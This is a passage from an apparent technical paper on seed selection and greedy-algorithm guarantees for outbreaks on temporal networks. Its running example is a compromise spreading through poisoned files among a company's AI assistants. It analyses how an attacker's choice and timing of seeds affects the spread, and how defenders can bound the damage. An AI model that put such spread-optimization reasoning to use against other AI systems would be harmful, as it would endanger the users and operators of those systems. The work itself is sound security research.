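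If the probability for a pair is the same at all their contacts, we can flip one coin for the pair in advance. We keep all the pair's contact arrows if it lands heads and delete them all if it lands tails. With heads, the first contact after the compromise transmits it, and later ones make no difference. The outbreak is again the set of agents that the seeds can reach, so Gayraud and colleagues conclude that the spread function is monotone and submodular.

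Each coin is assigned to a pair of agents, but the order of contacts still matters. In one example, live connections lead from the seed to every agent on the merged map, yet one agent escapes because its contact with the agent that would have compromised it happens before that agent is itself compromised.

Gayraud and colleagues prove the same for a persistent threshold model, in which an agent remembers the influence of every compromised agent it has met. Suppose an assistant gives three colleagues weight 1/3 each and meets one compromised colleague on Monday and another on Tuesday. Their combined weight is then 2/3, so by Tuesday evening the assistant has been compromised with probability 2/3, even though it never met both on the same day. As on a fixed network, each agent in the proof picks at most one colleague in advance and keeps only its contacts with that colleague.

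### Agents compromised too early

Erkol and colleagues give a four-agent example in which recovery breaks both properties. Transmission is one-shot and always succeeds (λ = 1). Their totals result if X meets Z and Y meets W on Monday, and Z meets W on Tuesday.

| Seeds | Newly compromised on Monday | Newly compromised on Tuesday | Outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | W | 3 |
| X and Z | none | none | 2 |
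| X and Y | Z and W | none | 4 |
| X, Y and Z | W | none | 4 |

When X is the only seed, it compromises Z on Monday, and Z compromises W on Tuesday. If Z is also a seed, it can spread the compromise only on Monday, when its only contact is X. Z has recovered by Tuesday, so W is not compromised. Adding Z to {X} therefore changes the outbreak size by 2 − 3 = −1, so the spread function is not monotone. Adding Z to {X, Y} changes it by 4 − 4 = 0, because Y compromises W anyway. The function is not submodular either, since submodularity would require the change for the smaller set, −1, to be at least the change for the larger set, 0.

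If an extra seed can shrink the expected outbreak, the spread function is neither monotone nor submodular. Suppose adding Z to some set S lowers the expected outbreak size. Adding Z to the set of all other agents can't lower it, since every agent is then a seed and the outbreak has the largest possible size. Z therefore adds more to the larger set than to S. So every submodular spread function that counts agents is monotone, but the converse is false.

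The failure doesn't require certain transmission or immediate recovery. Suppose λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. Three seeds each meet Z on Monday, and Z meets ten other assistants on Tuesday. The chance that at least one seed compromises Z is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If that happens, Z is sure to be still spreading on Tuesday and compromises five of the ten on average. The expected outbreak size is

$$3 + 0.875 \times (1 + 5) = 8.25.$$

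If Z is a fourth seed, there is a 25% chance that it recovers at the end of Monday, and the expected outbreak size becomes

$$4 + 0.75 \times 5 = 7.75.$$

Adding the extra seed lowers the average number of compromised agents by 0.5. A similar network exists for any positive λ and μ. If Z is a seed, the chance that it is still spreading on Tuesday is 1 − μ. If Z is not a seed but has enough seeds around it, the chance that they compromise it on Monday is higher than that. With enough contacts on Tuesday, the loss from seeding Z outweighs the one agent that the extra seed is certain to add. A general proof is therefore impossible if agents have any positive probability of recovering and are permanently immune afterward.

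The loss can be much larger. In another example by Erkol and colleagues, agent 1 meets agent 2 on the first day, agent 2 meets agent 3 on the second day, and so on. With certain, one-shot transmission, agent 1 alone compromises all 30 agents in a chain of 30. Adding agent 10 as a seed reduces the outbreak to 10 agents, because agent 10 has already recovered when agent 9 meets it. Adding agent 2 instead reduces the outbreak to 2. Erkol and colleagues call this network unrealistic because only one pair meets each day, but they expect the same blocking to cause violations in real networks. In their simulations, violations were common when seeds were chosen at random and almost absent when they were chosen greedily.

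### A seed that makes another seed more valuable

The one-shot example by Gayraud and colleagues shows how blocking affects the value of other seeds. It has six named agents, v₁ to v₆, and N further agents that only v₄ can compromise. With N = 24, the total matches the company's 30 assistants. Every day, v₁ can compromise v₂, v₂ and v₅ can compromise v₃, and v₆ can compromise v₄. The connection from v₃ to v₄ exists only on day 3. Transmission is again certain.

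| Seeds | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | 24 others | 28 |
| v₁, v₅ | v₂, v₃ | none | none | none | 4 |
| v₁, v₆ | v₂, v₄ | v₃, 24 others | none | none | 29 |
| v₁, v₅, v₆ | v₂, v₃, v₄ | 24 others | none | none | 30 |

Starting from v₁ alone, the compromise reaches v₃ on day 2, in time for v₃'s connection to v₄ on day 3. Adding v₅ to the starting set compromises v₃ on day 1, so v₃ can spread the compromise only on day 2, when it has no agent to pass it to. This reduces the outbreak from 28 agents to 4.

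Another possible seed, v₆, compromises v₄ directly. If v₁ is the only other seed, v₆ adds just itself, because v₁ would have reached all the others anyway. If v₅ is a seed too, v₆ adds 26 agents: itself, v₄ and the 24 others that v₅ had kept from being compromised. For general N, the gains are 1 and N + 2. Gayraud and colleagues give N + 3 for the outbreak from v₁, where a count of the agents gives N + 4, and they give N + 3 instead of N + 2 for the larger gain. These differences don't affect the argument.

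The damage from v₅ depends entirely on when it starts. If the attacker starts v₅ one day later, v₂ and v₅ both reach v₃ on day 2, v₃ reaches v₄ on day 3, and the outbreak grows to 29. Gayraud and colleagues call a model timing-insensitive if starting all seeds at the beginning is always at least as good as starting some of them later. One-shot transmission is timing-sensitive, and in experiments on real contact data they also found large benefits from choosing the starting times.

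Zahoor, Gillani and Bashir (2024), in *Influence Maximization on Temporal Networks with Persistent and Reactive Behaviors*, give an eight-agent example with the same mechanism. One seed compromises 6 agents, and adding a second reduces this to 4. Adding a third seed to these two raises the total by 4, but adding it to the first seed alone raises the total by only 1. They use this example to show that the guarantee fails in models where agents become inactive and can't become active again.

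### Transmission probabilities that rise

The persistent cascade has no recovery, but it can fail in a similar way when probabilities vary. Gayraud and colleagues take the same network and add a connection from v₃ to v₄ on day 2 that transmits with a small probability ε. All other connections still transmit with certainty, and a compromised agent still has only one attempt to compromise each other agent.

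If v₁ is the only seed, v₃ is compromised on day 2. Its next contact with v₄ is on day 3 and is certain to succeed, so the outbreak reaches 28 agents. If v₅ is also a seed, v₃ is compromised on day 1 and uses its only attempt on day 2. The expected outbreak size falls to 4 + 25ε, which is 6.5 for ε = 0.1. Adding v₆ as a third seed raises it to 30, a gain of 23.5 agents, whereas adding v₆ to v₁ alone gains 1.

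Probabilities are likely to vary in this way in practice. For example, two assistants may exchange one file on Monday and ten on Tuesday. If each file has a 10% chance of transmitting the compromise, the chance is 10% on Monday and about 65% on Tuesday. If a day's exchange counts as the single attempt, an agent compromised before Monday uses its attempt on Monday, when it is less likely to succeed. Gayraud and colleagues had this problem in their data, where the number of interactions between the same two people varied between intervals.

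The guarantee can fail only if transmission probabilities rise over time, though. To see why, we can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each pair and let the attempt succeed if the number is below the transmission probability at that contact. If the probabilities never rise, an agent that would succeed at a later contact would also have succeeded at an earlier one. It therefore loses nothing by being compromised early, and the guarantee survives. The probabilities might follow this pattern in a company whose filters steadily improve. If agents instead make a new attempt at every contact, the guarantee survives whether the probabilities rise or fall, because a failed attempt on Monday doesn't use up the one on Tuesday.

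### Influence that lasts only one day

Gayraud and colleagues also study a threshold model without memory. Each agent's threshold stays the same throughout, but the agent adds up only the weights of the compromised agents it meets on the same day. Suppose an assistant U gives weight 1/3 to each of three other agents, and meets the first on Monday and the other two together on Tuesday.

| Seeds | Weight on Monday | Weight on Tuesday | Chance that U is compromised |
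|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| First and third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First and second | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If U's threshold is above 1/3, a weight of 1/3 on Monday and again on Tuesday does not compromise U on either day. Adding the third colleague to the first therefore adds 0 to the chance that U is compromised, while adding the third to the first and second adds 1/3. The third colleague also counts toward the outbreak, so the gains in outbreak size are 1 and 4/3. Submodularity fails because the gain is larger for the larger seed set.

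Diminishing returns fail here because Monday's influence on U no longer counts on later days, while U's threshold stays the same. A seed that only gives U the same weight it already receives on another day adds nothing, but two seeds that influence U on the same day can together cross the threshold. Early compromise is not the cause, since agents never recover in this model, and Gayraud and colleagues state that it is monotone and timing-insensitive.

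The proof works if either assumption is changed. If U remembers Monday's influence, the model becomes the persistent threshold model, and the third colleague adds 1/3 to the chance that U is compromised, whether or not the second is a seed. If U instead draws a new threshold each day, the draw can be modeled as U picking at most one of that day's contacts at random, with probabilities equal to their weights. These picks are the contact arrows in the time-expanded graph, and the third colleague adds 2/9 whether or not the second is a seed.

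A measured yielding rate therefore isn't enough to choose between these models for a real assistant. An assistant that receives a suspicious request from one colleague on Monday and from another on Tuesday may or may not still have Monday's request in its memory, and the guarantee can depend on whether it does.

### The condition behind the proofs

Setting the thresholds aside, the other examples have a common cause. For one draw of all the chance events, let a_uv(s) be the day on which agent u would compromise agent v if u itself were compromised on day s. If u would never compromise v, set a_uv(s) to infinity. The proof works if

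$$a_{uv}(s) \le a_{uv}(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \le s'.$$

In words, if u is compromised earlier, it never transmits later than it otherwise would, and it never loses a transmission altogether.

To see why this is enough, follow the fastest route from one seed to some agent. Other seeds may compromise agents along the route earlier than this seed would have. Under the condition, that can only speed up the rest of the route. The day on which a seed set S compromises agent v is therefore the earliest day on which any one of its members would have done so alone:

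$$T_v(S) = \min_{w \in S} T_v(\{w\}).$$

An agent is compromised by the end exactly when at least one of the seeds would have compromised it alone. The outbreak from a set of seeds is therefore the union of the outbreaks from each seed alone, and its size is a coverage function. The union property fails in the four-agent example, where X alone compromises W but X and Z together don't.

Permanent infection satisfies the condition because an agent compromised on Monday can use every contact available to an agent compromised on Wednesday, and perhaps some earlier ones. One-shot transmission violates it because an agent compromised on Thursday can compromise another agent it meets only on Friday, but an agent compromised on Monday can't.

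On a fixed network, recovery doesn't violate the condition, because an agent has the same opportunities to transmit before it recovers, whenever it is compromised. Earlier compromise only moves its transmissions to earlier dates. Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, prove that the live connections can be drawn in advance for every time-homogeneous SIR model, meaning one whose rules do not depend on the date. Models with time-ordered contacts are not time-homogeneous.

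A single pair with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25 shows the difference. If the two are in contact every day, with no deadline, the compromised agent eventually transmits with probability 0.8, whatever day it was compromised. If they meet only on day 5, an agent compromised on day 4 transmits with probability 0.5. A seed active since day 1 must first avoid recovery at the end of each of the first four days, so it transmits with probability 0.75⁴ × 0.5, or about 0.16.

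### Patching, clearing and reactivation

In the SIR model, an agent becomes immune only because it was compromised. Security teams often make agents immune in other ways, and whether the guarantee holds depends on how they do it.

Suppose the team patches every assistant on a scheduled date and the patch gives permanent protection. If the patch arrives on Friday, an assistant compromised on Monday and one compromised on Wednesday both stop spreading that day, and a clean assistant becomes immune. Compromising an assistant earlier still never hurts the attacker, so the condition holds. The dates may be random and may differ between assistants, as long as they don't depend on the outbreak. Erkol and colleagues also draw the possible recovery dates in advance in their simulations, but a date takes effect only if the agent is infected at that time, so clean agents remain vulnerable and the guarantee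 is lost.

A team may also clear an assistant's memory without making it immune. In the time-expanded graph, clearing deletes the waiting arrow for that assistant and day. The contact arrows into the same copy stay, because a poisoned file can compromise the assistant again. If we count an agent as compromised when at least one of its copies can be reached, the outbreak is still the union of the sets reached by the individual seeds, so the spread function is monotone and submodular even though agents recover.

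The proof requires that an already compromised assistant be treated no better than a clean one. If both read the same poisoned file on the day of the clearing, both must end the day in the same state. The proof would fail if a compromised assistant became more careful after it was cleared, because an early compromise would then protect it later. In this model, an attacker may also do better by starting a seed just before an important contact than by starting it early and risking that someone clears it first.

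The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* seem closer to clearing without immunity than to SIR, because newly cleared assistants could catch the compromise again. Recovery alone is therefore not enough reason to give up the guarantee for such systems. A defender first needs to know whether cleared assistants are as vulnerable as before.

Zahoor and colleagues propose a related repair. In their model, an agent that does not try to spread for a certain time becomes inactive, but contact with an active agent can reactivate it. They state that this makes the spread function monotone and submodular, but in their proof they assume the crucial step, that additional seeds can only increase influence.

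Whether that is true depends on what happens when two active agents meet. Suppose agents become inactive after more than two days without an attempt, X meets Z on day 2, and Z meets W on day 4. If only X is a seed, it can compromise Z on day 2, and Z can still try to compromise W on day 4. If Z is also a seed from day 0, it is still active when it meets X, so the meeting does not reactivate it. By day 4, Z has gone four days without an attempt and is inactive, so the extra seed again protects W.

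The repair works if every contact that could have compromised a clean agent also resets the clock of an active one. The transmission probability also decays with the time since compromise, so that time would have to be reset too. The model's definition doesn't include these rules, and the theorem doesn't follow without them.

### Which models keep the guarantee

In the table, "no" under monotone or submodular means that at least one network violates the property, not that greedy selection does badly on most networks. Every model except the one in the last row has time-ordered contacts.

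| Spreading rule | Monotone | Submodular | Sensitive to seed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent infection, new attempt at every contact | yes | yes | no |
| One attempt per pair, constant or falling probabilities | yes | yes | no |
| One attempt per pair, probabilities that can rise | no | no | yes |
| Threshold, influence accumulates over time | yes | yes | no |
| Threshold, only the same day's influence counts | yes | no | no |
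| One-shot transmission (μ = 1) | no | no | yes |
| Recovery with immunity (0 < μ < 1) | no | no | yes |
| Scheduled patches that protect every agent | yes | yes | no |
| Clearing without immunity | yes | yes | yes |
| Recovery with immunity on a fixed network | yes | yes | no |

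## How badly greedy selection can fail, and which bounds remain

Recovery with immunity breaks the proof that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best result. Under one-shot transmission, greedy selection's share of the best result can be arbitrarily close to zero on some networks, and no other fast method can guarantee a fixed share either. A defender can still put an upper limit on the damage by using a spreading model that reaches at least as many agents and keeps the guarantee.

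### A network where greedy selection gets a tenth of the best

The following network is an original example, not one from the literature. It has 111 assistants, transmission is one-shot and certain, and the attacker can afford two seeds. The contacts are:

- Day 1: s meets a and b, and D meets five assistants that have no other contacts.
- Day 2: a meets x, and b meets c.
- Day 3: c meets x.
- Day 4: x meets 100 further assistants.

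| Seeds | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Outbreak size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 others | none | none | none | 6 |
| s | a, b | x, c | none | none | 5 |
| D and s | 5 others, a, b | x, c | none | none | 11 |
| s and a | b | c | x | 100 others | 105 |

If s is the only seed, a compromises x on day 2. On day 3 x meets only c, which is already compromised, and by day 4 x has recovered. If a is also a seed, it can spread the compromise only on day 1 and has recovered by the time it meets x. So x stays clean until c compromises it on day 3, and x can then spread the compromise to its 100 contacts on day 4.

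Greedy selection first takes D, which leads to 6 compromised agents. On its own, s leads to 5, and every other seed leads to at most 2. D's group has no contact with the rest, so after D is chosen, s still adds 5 agents and a adds only 2. Greedy selection therefore takes s second and ends with 11 compromised agents, which is 10.5% of the 105 that s and a compromise together.

No pair of seeds beats s and a. The 100 assistants can be reached only if c compromises x on day 3, which requires s to compromise b on day 1 and b to compromise c on day 2, so s must be a seed. The other seed must keep a from compromising x on day 2 while leaving x clean, and only choosing a does that.

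With N assistants in place of the 100, greedy selection gets 11 out of N + 5, which is 1.1% for N = 1,000 and falls towards zero as N grows. A larger budget doesn't help in general, because with k seeds and k − 1 separate groups like D's, greedy selection takes all the groups and then s, and again misses the N assistants.

Erkol and colleagues suggest that the good results of greedy selection in their simulations may reflect an undiscovered performance guarantee. The example rules out a guarantee that holds for every temporal network, so any such guarantee would have to assume something about the contacts or about recovery.

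Greedy selection fails on this network only if recovery is almost certain. At μ = 0.95, x has a 5% chance of still spreading on day 4, so s alone averages 10 agents. Greedy selection then starts with s, adds a and averages about 100. If D's group had 11 members instead of 6, greedy selection would fail again, reaching 21 agents instead of 100. At μ = 0.25, s alone averages 80, and adding a raises this only to about 86.

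### No fast method can guarantee a fixed share

Two simple repairs would work in the example. The attacker could run greedy selection once from each possible first seed, since starting from s leads it to add a. The attacker could also swap seeds afterwards. Replacing D with a raises the outbreak from 11 to 105. *Influence persistence maximization in temporal social networks* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replacement for a related problem that is not submodular, keeping influence going for as long as possible.

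Both repairs fail if two assistants, a and a′, lead from s to x on day 2. Seeding one of them gains nothing, because the other still compromises x too early. With three seeds and two groups like D's, greedy selection compromises 18 agents if its starting seed leads it to s and both groups, and no other starting seed does better. Swapping any one seed doesn't improve on 18 either. The best three seeds, s, a and a′, compromise 106.

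The same kind of blocking can encode set cover, the NP-hard problem behind the hardness results for fixed networks. Take one agent for each set and one for each element, with these contacts:

- Day 1: each set agent meets the agents of its elements, and r meets s.
- Day 2: s meets b and every element agent.
- Day 3: b meets c, and every element agent meets x.
- Day 4: c meets x.
- Day 5: x meets N further agents.

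The attacker has k + 1 seeds. To reach the N agents, the compromise must arrive at x on day 4, through r, s, b and c, so r has to be a seed. But on day 2, s also compromises every element agent that is still clean, and any of these would compromise x on day 3, a day too early. The attacker must therefore use the remaining k seeds to compromise every element agent by the end of day 1, which is possible exactly when some k sets cover all the elements. Seeding an element agent directly is no better than seeding a set that contains it, and seeding s cuts the route to b.

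If a cover exists, the best outbreak includes all N agents; otherwise, it includes only those of the N that are seeds. For large enough N, a method that always achieved even 1% of the best outbreak's size could tell these cases apart and thus solve set cover. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of that size under one-shot transmission with time-ordered contacts. Kempe and colleagues' result for fixed thresholds on a fixed network has the same form.

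### Guarantees for functions that are nearly submodular

A weaker guarantee can survive if the function violates diminishing returns only mildly. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measured this with the submodularity ratio γ. They wanted to explain why greedy selection of variables for a linear regression works so well even though the quality of fit is not submodular. The ratio compares what seeds add separately with what they add together:

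$$\gamma = \min_{L,\,S}\; \frac{\sum_{v \in S}\big[f(L \cup \{v\}) - f(L)\big]}{f(L \cup S) - f(L)},$$

where S has at most k members and shares none with L. If γ = 0.5, some group of seeds adds twice as much together as its members do separately. A submodular function has a ratio of at least 1.

The ratio fits into the earlier proof at one point. In the middle inequality, the separate gains of the best seeds no longer cover their joint gain, but they cover at least γ times as much. Each choice then closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap instead of 1/k, so greedy selection is guaranteed a share of

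$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)^k \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-\gamma}.$$

The left inequality of that proof still requires f to be monotone. The threshold model in which only the same day's influence counts meets this condition. In the earlier example, assistant U gives weight 1/3 to each of three colleagues and meets the first on Monday and the other two on Tuesday. If the first is already a seed, seeding either of the others adds 1 agent, but seeding both adds 7/3. The ratio is 2 ÷ (7/3) = 6/7, which lowers the guarantee for two seeds from 75% to 67.3%.

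The guarantee based on the ratio can also be far below what greedy selection achieves. Suppose U is certain to compromise 30 further assistants on Wednesday. The second and third colleagues still add 1 each separately, but together they now add 37/3, so γ is at most 0.16 and the guarantee for two seeds drops to about 16%. This violation occurs at a seed set that greedy selection never visits. Greedy selection takes U first, then any of the three colleagues, which is the best possible pair.

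Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, therefore also define a greedy submodularity ratio, which considers only the sets that greedy selection passes through. It is 1 in this example, so the full 75% is restored. They add a second number, the curvature α, which is the largest fraction of its gain that a seed can lose when others are present. The guarantee becomes

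$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma}\big),$$

and for every α and γ there are functions on which greedy selection does no better than the version of this formula for finite k. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the guarantee is 78.7%. Outbreaks often have α = 1, though, because an agent that another seed is certain to compromise adds nothing once that seed is present.

One usually can't compute these numbers for a real network. Computing the greedy ratio requires the value of every set of k seeds, which would already identify the best set. The guarantee is useful when one can prove a lower bound on γ, as Das and Kempe do for regression and Bian and colleagues do for experimental design. Neither result covers outbreaks on temporal networks.

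Another approach measures the violation in agents. A function is ε-approximately submodular if a seed adds at most ε more agents to a set than to any of its subsets. Lamprou, Sigalas and colleagues (2025), in *Approximations for Fault-Tolerant Total and Partial Positive Influence Domination*, cite a guarantee of (1 − 1/e)(best − kε) for such functions. With three seeds, a best outbreak of 12 and ε = 0.1, this is 7.4 agents, compared with 7.6 when ε = 0. They also prove that every function on a finite set meets the definition for some ε, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is small enough. In the 111-agent example, a adds 2 agents alone and 100 after s, so ε is at least 98. Because 105 − 2 × 98 is negative, the formula would be worthless even if f were monotone.

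It isn't monotone, and this rules out all of these guarantees for recovery with immunity. Adding b to s and a, for example, reduces the outbreak from 105 agents to 3. Santiago and Yoshida (2020), in *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio*, extended the idea to functions that can fall. They call f γ-weakly submodular, for some γ between 0 (excluded) and 1, if any two disjoint sets A and B satisfy

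$$\sum_{v \in B} f_A(v) \;\ge\; \min\Big\{\gamma f_A(B),\; \frac{1}{\gamma} f_A(B)\Big\},$$

where f_A(B) is the gain from adding B to A. The second term matters when B lowers the total. A randomized version of greedy selection, which picks at random among the k most promising candidates in each round, then gets an average share of about γe^(−1/γ) for large k. This is 36.8% for γ = 1 but only 6.8% for γ = 0.5.

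Even this condition can fail on temporal networks with recovery. Erkol and colleagues give an example with one-shot, certain transmission, in which adding three seeds separately to an existing one changes the outbreak by −1, 0 and +1, but adding all three together changes it by +1. The condition requires the sum of the separate changes, which is 0, to be at least γ, so no positive γ works. The failure is more extreme in the network with two early routes to x, where adding either a or a′ to s gains 0 but adding both gains 100.

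### An upper limit that survives recovery

The defender mainly needs to know how much damage the best seeds could do, and this can be bounded from above without any form of submodularity under recovery. Suppose a model with recovery and a model with permanent infection start from the same seeds and use the same random draws, made in advance, to determine whether each contact would transmit. Permanent infection then compromises every agent that the recovery model does. This follows by induction over days, because any agent that transmits in the recovery model is also compromised by that day under permanent infection, where it never stops spreading.

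So f_rec(S) ≤ f_perm(S) for every seed set S. Greedy selection keeps its guarantee under permanent infection, and if it chooses the set G there, then

$$\max_{|S| = k} f_{\text{rec}}(S) \;\le\; \max_{|S| = k} f_{\text{perm}}(S) \;\le\; \frac{f_{\text{perm}}(G)}{1 - (1 - 1/k)^k}.$$

In the 111-agent example, s alone compromises 105 agents under permanent infection, because x is still spreading on day 4. Greedy selection takes s, then D, and reaches all 111. Dividing 111 by 0.75 gives an upper bound of 148, but the network has only 111 agents, so the bound is 111. Under recovery, the best two seeds compromise 105 agents. A defender who wrongly applied the guarantee under recovery would divide greedy selection's result of 11 by 0.75 and conclude that no two seeds could compromise more than 14.7 agents.

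The cap is of little use when permanent infection reaches nearly everyone. For three seeds in a company of 30, the formula gives a cap of at least 30 once G compromises more than 21 agents on average. The last-round limit from the fixed-network proof, which adds the k largest remaining gains to f_perm(G), may still be lower. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, even random seeds compromised 18 to 30 assistants, so neither limit would narrow the possible range much.

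Long gaps between contacts also make the cap loose. Suppose μ = 0.25 and a route has three contacts, on days 5, 10 and 15. An agent has four chances to recover before each contact, so the probability that it is still spreading at that contact is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Assuming permanent infection therefore overstates the chance of reaching the end of the route by a factor of about 32.

A model without immunity, in which recovered agents can be compromised again, gives a tighter cap and also keeps the guarantee. When both models use the same draws for transmission and recovery, any agent spreading on a given day with immunity is also spreading that day without it. The two models can differ only if an agent is exposed again after its first compromise. This never happens on the route with contacts on days 5, 10 and 15, so the factor of 32 disappears. In the 111-agent example, the cap stays at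 111 because c compromises x a second time on day 3. The cap is likely to be loose among agents in constant contact that keep compromising one another.

The cap also shows how good a given set of seeds is. Suppose greedy selection averages 12 agents with three seeds under clearing without immunity, which gives a cap of 17. If greedy selection then finds three seeds that average 11 under recovery with immunity, those seeds achieve at least 65% of the best possible result on this network.

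The 1 − 1/e limit on efficient algorithms applies to this divisor too. *Algorithms and Complexity of Influence Maximization on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) shows that the limit still holds on networks without loops, where spread can go only one way. A single day of contacts can produce the hard cases.

The guarantee is weaker if some seeds cost more than others. Suppose the budget is 10, assistant P costs 1 and leads to 2 compromised agents, and assistant Q costs 10 and leads to 15. Greedy selection by gain per unit of cost picks P first, which leaves too little budget for Q. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes two remedies for monotone submodular functions. Taking the better of the greedy result and the best single seed within the budget guarantees half of 1 − 1/e, or 31.6%, of the optimum. Running the greedy method from every set of up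 to three seeds within the budget restores the full 1 − 1/e.

### Using bounds from both sides

The cap uses half of an idea that Lu, Chen and Lakshmanan (2015), in *From Competition to Complementarity*, call sandwich approximation. They study two products that can make each other more attractive, so that their spread need not be submodular. Their method works for any function f that lies between two submodular functions, f_low and f_up:

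1. Run greedy selection on f_low, f and f_up.
2. Evaluate the three resulting seed sets with f, and keep the best.

If S_up is the set chosen for f_up, the result is at least

$$\frac{f(S_{\text{up}})}{f_{\text{up}}(S_{\text{up}})}\,\Big(1 - \frac1e\Big)$$

of the best. The reasoning is the same as for the cap, since S_up gets at least 1 − 1/e of the best value of f_up, which is at least the best value of f. Lu and colleagues give a similar factor for f_low, but it depends on the unknown best set. They warn that a loose upper function, such as a constant, yields only a trivial guarantee.

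In the 111-agent example, f_up can be the count under permanent infection, and f_low can count only the seeds and the agents compromised on day 1. All three runs choose D and s, so the method misses the pair s and a. For two seeds, 75% replaces 1 − 1/e, so the method guarantees 11/111 × 75%, or 7.4%, of the best result.

Lu and colleagues also show that reverse sampling works if, in every draw, the outbreak from a set of seeds is the union of the outbreaks from each seed alone. Permanent infection and clearing without immunity have this property, so reverse sampling can compute their caps quickly. Reverse sampling fails under recovery with immunity. In the 111-agent example, it would estimate an outbreak of 5 instead of 105 for the seeds s and a, because neither seed alone reaches the 100 assistants.

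### When one fixed source should transmit

An attacker who controls a single agent must instead choose when that agent passes the compromise on. Deligkas, Döring and colleagues study this problem in *Being an Influencer is Hard* (2023). In their model, the source may transmit at most b times, every contact with a spreading agent succeeds, and a compromised agent stays active for δ steps. Each further contact with an active agent resets its clock to δ, which they call renewal.

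Maximizing the number of agents ever reached is NP-hard even if the contact network is a tree. Deligkas and colleagues again prove this using set cover, with one transmission time for each set. They time the contacts so that each transmission travels down the tree separately, and the last contact on an element's branch occurs during a transmission only if the corresponding set contains that element. Choosing b times that reach every agent is then the same as choosing b sets that cover every element. The problem is also W[2]-hard in b, so even a small budget probably doesn't make large networks easy.

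The problem is still hard if the source must transmit exactly once in each of a series of short time windows, even on a star with at most three contacts in any step. It becomes easier if the contacts repeat with a short period, because one can try every set of transmission times within the first period. This takes time proportional to 2 to the power of the period, multiplied by a polynomial in the number of agents. But maximizing the number of agents active at the same moment is NP-hard even for a period of two steps.

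Greedy selection of transmission times still has the 1 − 1/e guarantee. Deligkas and colleagues prove that an agent's clock under several transmissions equals the highest value it would have under any one of them alone. The set of agents reached is therefore the union of the sets that each transmission reaches alone, so choosing the transmissions is again a coverage problem.

Without renewal, an extra transmission can reduce the number of agents compromised. Suppose a compromise lasts two days, s meets x on days 2 and 3, and x meets y on day 5. If s transmits only on day 3, x is still active on day 5 and compromises y. If s also transmits on day 1, x is compromised on day 2, can't renew the compromise on day 3, and is inactive by day 5. Deligkas and colleagues say that their hardness results also apply to this case, but their proof of the guarantee does not.

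Their results don't cover random transmission, permanent immunity after recovery or the choice of which agents to seed.

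## Simulations: how close greedy selection comes to the best seed set

On some networks with recovery, greedy selection produces an outbreak only a tenth as large as the best seed set would, but those networks need contacts in a very particular order. Simulations can show whether ordinary contact patterns cause similar failures. In the main test, Erkol and colleagues (2022) counted how often diminishing returns fail and, on the smaller networks, tried every possible seed set to find the best one. In every setting they tried, greedy selection's outbreaks averaged at least 97% of the size of the best outbreak.

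### Human contacts and random networks

The real data come from 12 records of contacts between people, either emails or physical proximity.

| Data | People | Layers | Time covered by one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in four departments | 309, 162, 89, 142 | 18 each | 33 days |
| High school, 2011, 2012 and 2013 | 126, 180, 327 | 11, 21, 14 | 4 hours |
| Hospital ward | 75 | 20 | 4 hours |
| Hypertext 2009 conference | 113 | 11 | 4 hours |
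| Primary school | 242 | 11 | 2 hours |
| Two workplaces | 92, 217 | 20 each | 8 hours |

Erkol and colleagues had prepared these networks for their 2020 paper. They cut each record into windows of equal length and merged the contacts within each window into one layer, so two people who exchanged forty emails in a month have the same single link as two who exchanged one. They chose the window lengths to get similar numbers of layers. They treated every link as two-way. They also dropped layers in which more than 90% of the people had no contacts, such as nights at a school, and they acknowledge that this cut-off is arbitrary.

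Each step of the spreading model uses one layer, and layers cover different lengths of time in different datasets, so the same recovery probability means very different spreading times. At μ = 0.25, a node spreads for four steps on average, which is 16 hours of recorded time in the high schools and about 133 days in the email data.

Each random network starts with a layer in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be in contact. Each later layer copies the one before, except that each contact has probability r of swapping partners with another contact. If i–j and v–w swap, they become i–w and v–j, so every agent keeps the same number of contacts. At r = 0, the network is effectively fixed. Many of the tests instead use layers drawn independently.

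The simulations also covered every possible network with four agents and three layers. Four agents form six pairs, so three layers have 18 possible contacts, each present or absent, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 networks. The four-agent example from the proofs, in which seeding Z protects W, is one of them if nobody meets on the third day.

### How often diminishing returns fail for random seeds

Each simulated run fixes all transmissions and possible recoveries in advance, so all seed sets face the same chance events. Erkol and colleagues pick three agents x, y and v at random and check whether v adds more to {x, y} than to {y} alone. The violation rate is the share of runs in which it does:

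$$g = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}\Big[f_q(\{x,y,v\}) - f_q(\{x,y\}) \;>\; f_q(\{y,v\}) - f_q(\{y\})\Big],$$

where f_q is the outbreak size in run q and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Ties don't count as violations.

The violation rate is zero under permanent infection, as the proof requires. Among the four-agent networks, it is highest at μ = 1 and λ = 0.9, since blocking needs both early compromise and recovery. The pattern is similar in random networks of 100 agents and in two of the real networks, a high school and the conference, although violations are rarer in the real ones. Violations are also much more common above the critical transmission probability than below it.

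To see how the network's properties affect the rate, Erkol and colleagues set λ = μ = 1 and varied one property at a time, using 10,000 random networks for each measurement. The standard case had 200 agents, ten layers, five contacts per agent in each layer and r = 0.2.

- **Size:** violations become more frequent as the number of agents grows.
- **Layers:** there are almost none with few layers, then the rate rises sharply and levels off. With a single layer there can be none, because the outbreak is just the seeds and their direct contacts.
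- **Density:** the rate peaks at an intermediate density and drops to zero at both ends. Seeds in a very sparse network rarely affect one another, and in a very dense one any seed reaches almost everyone.
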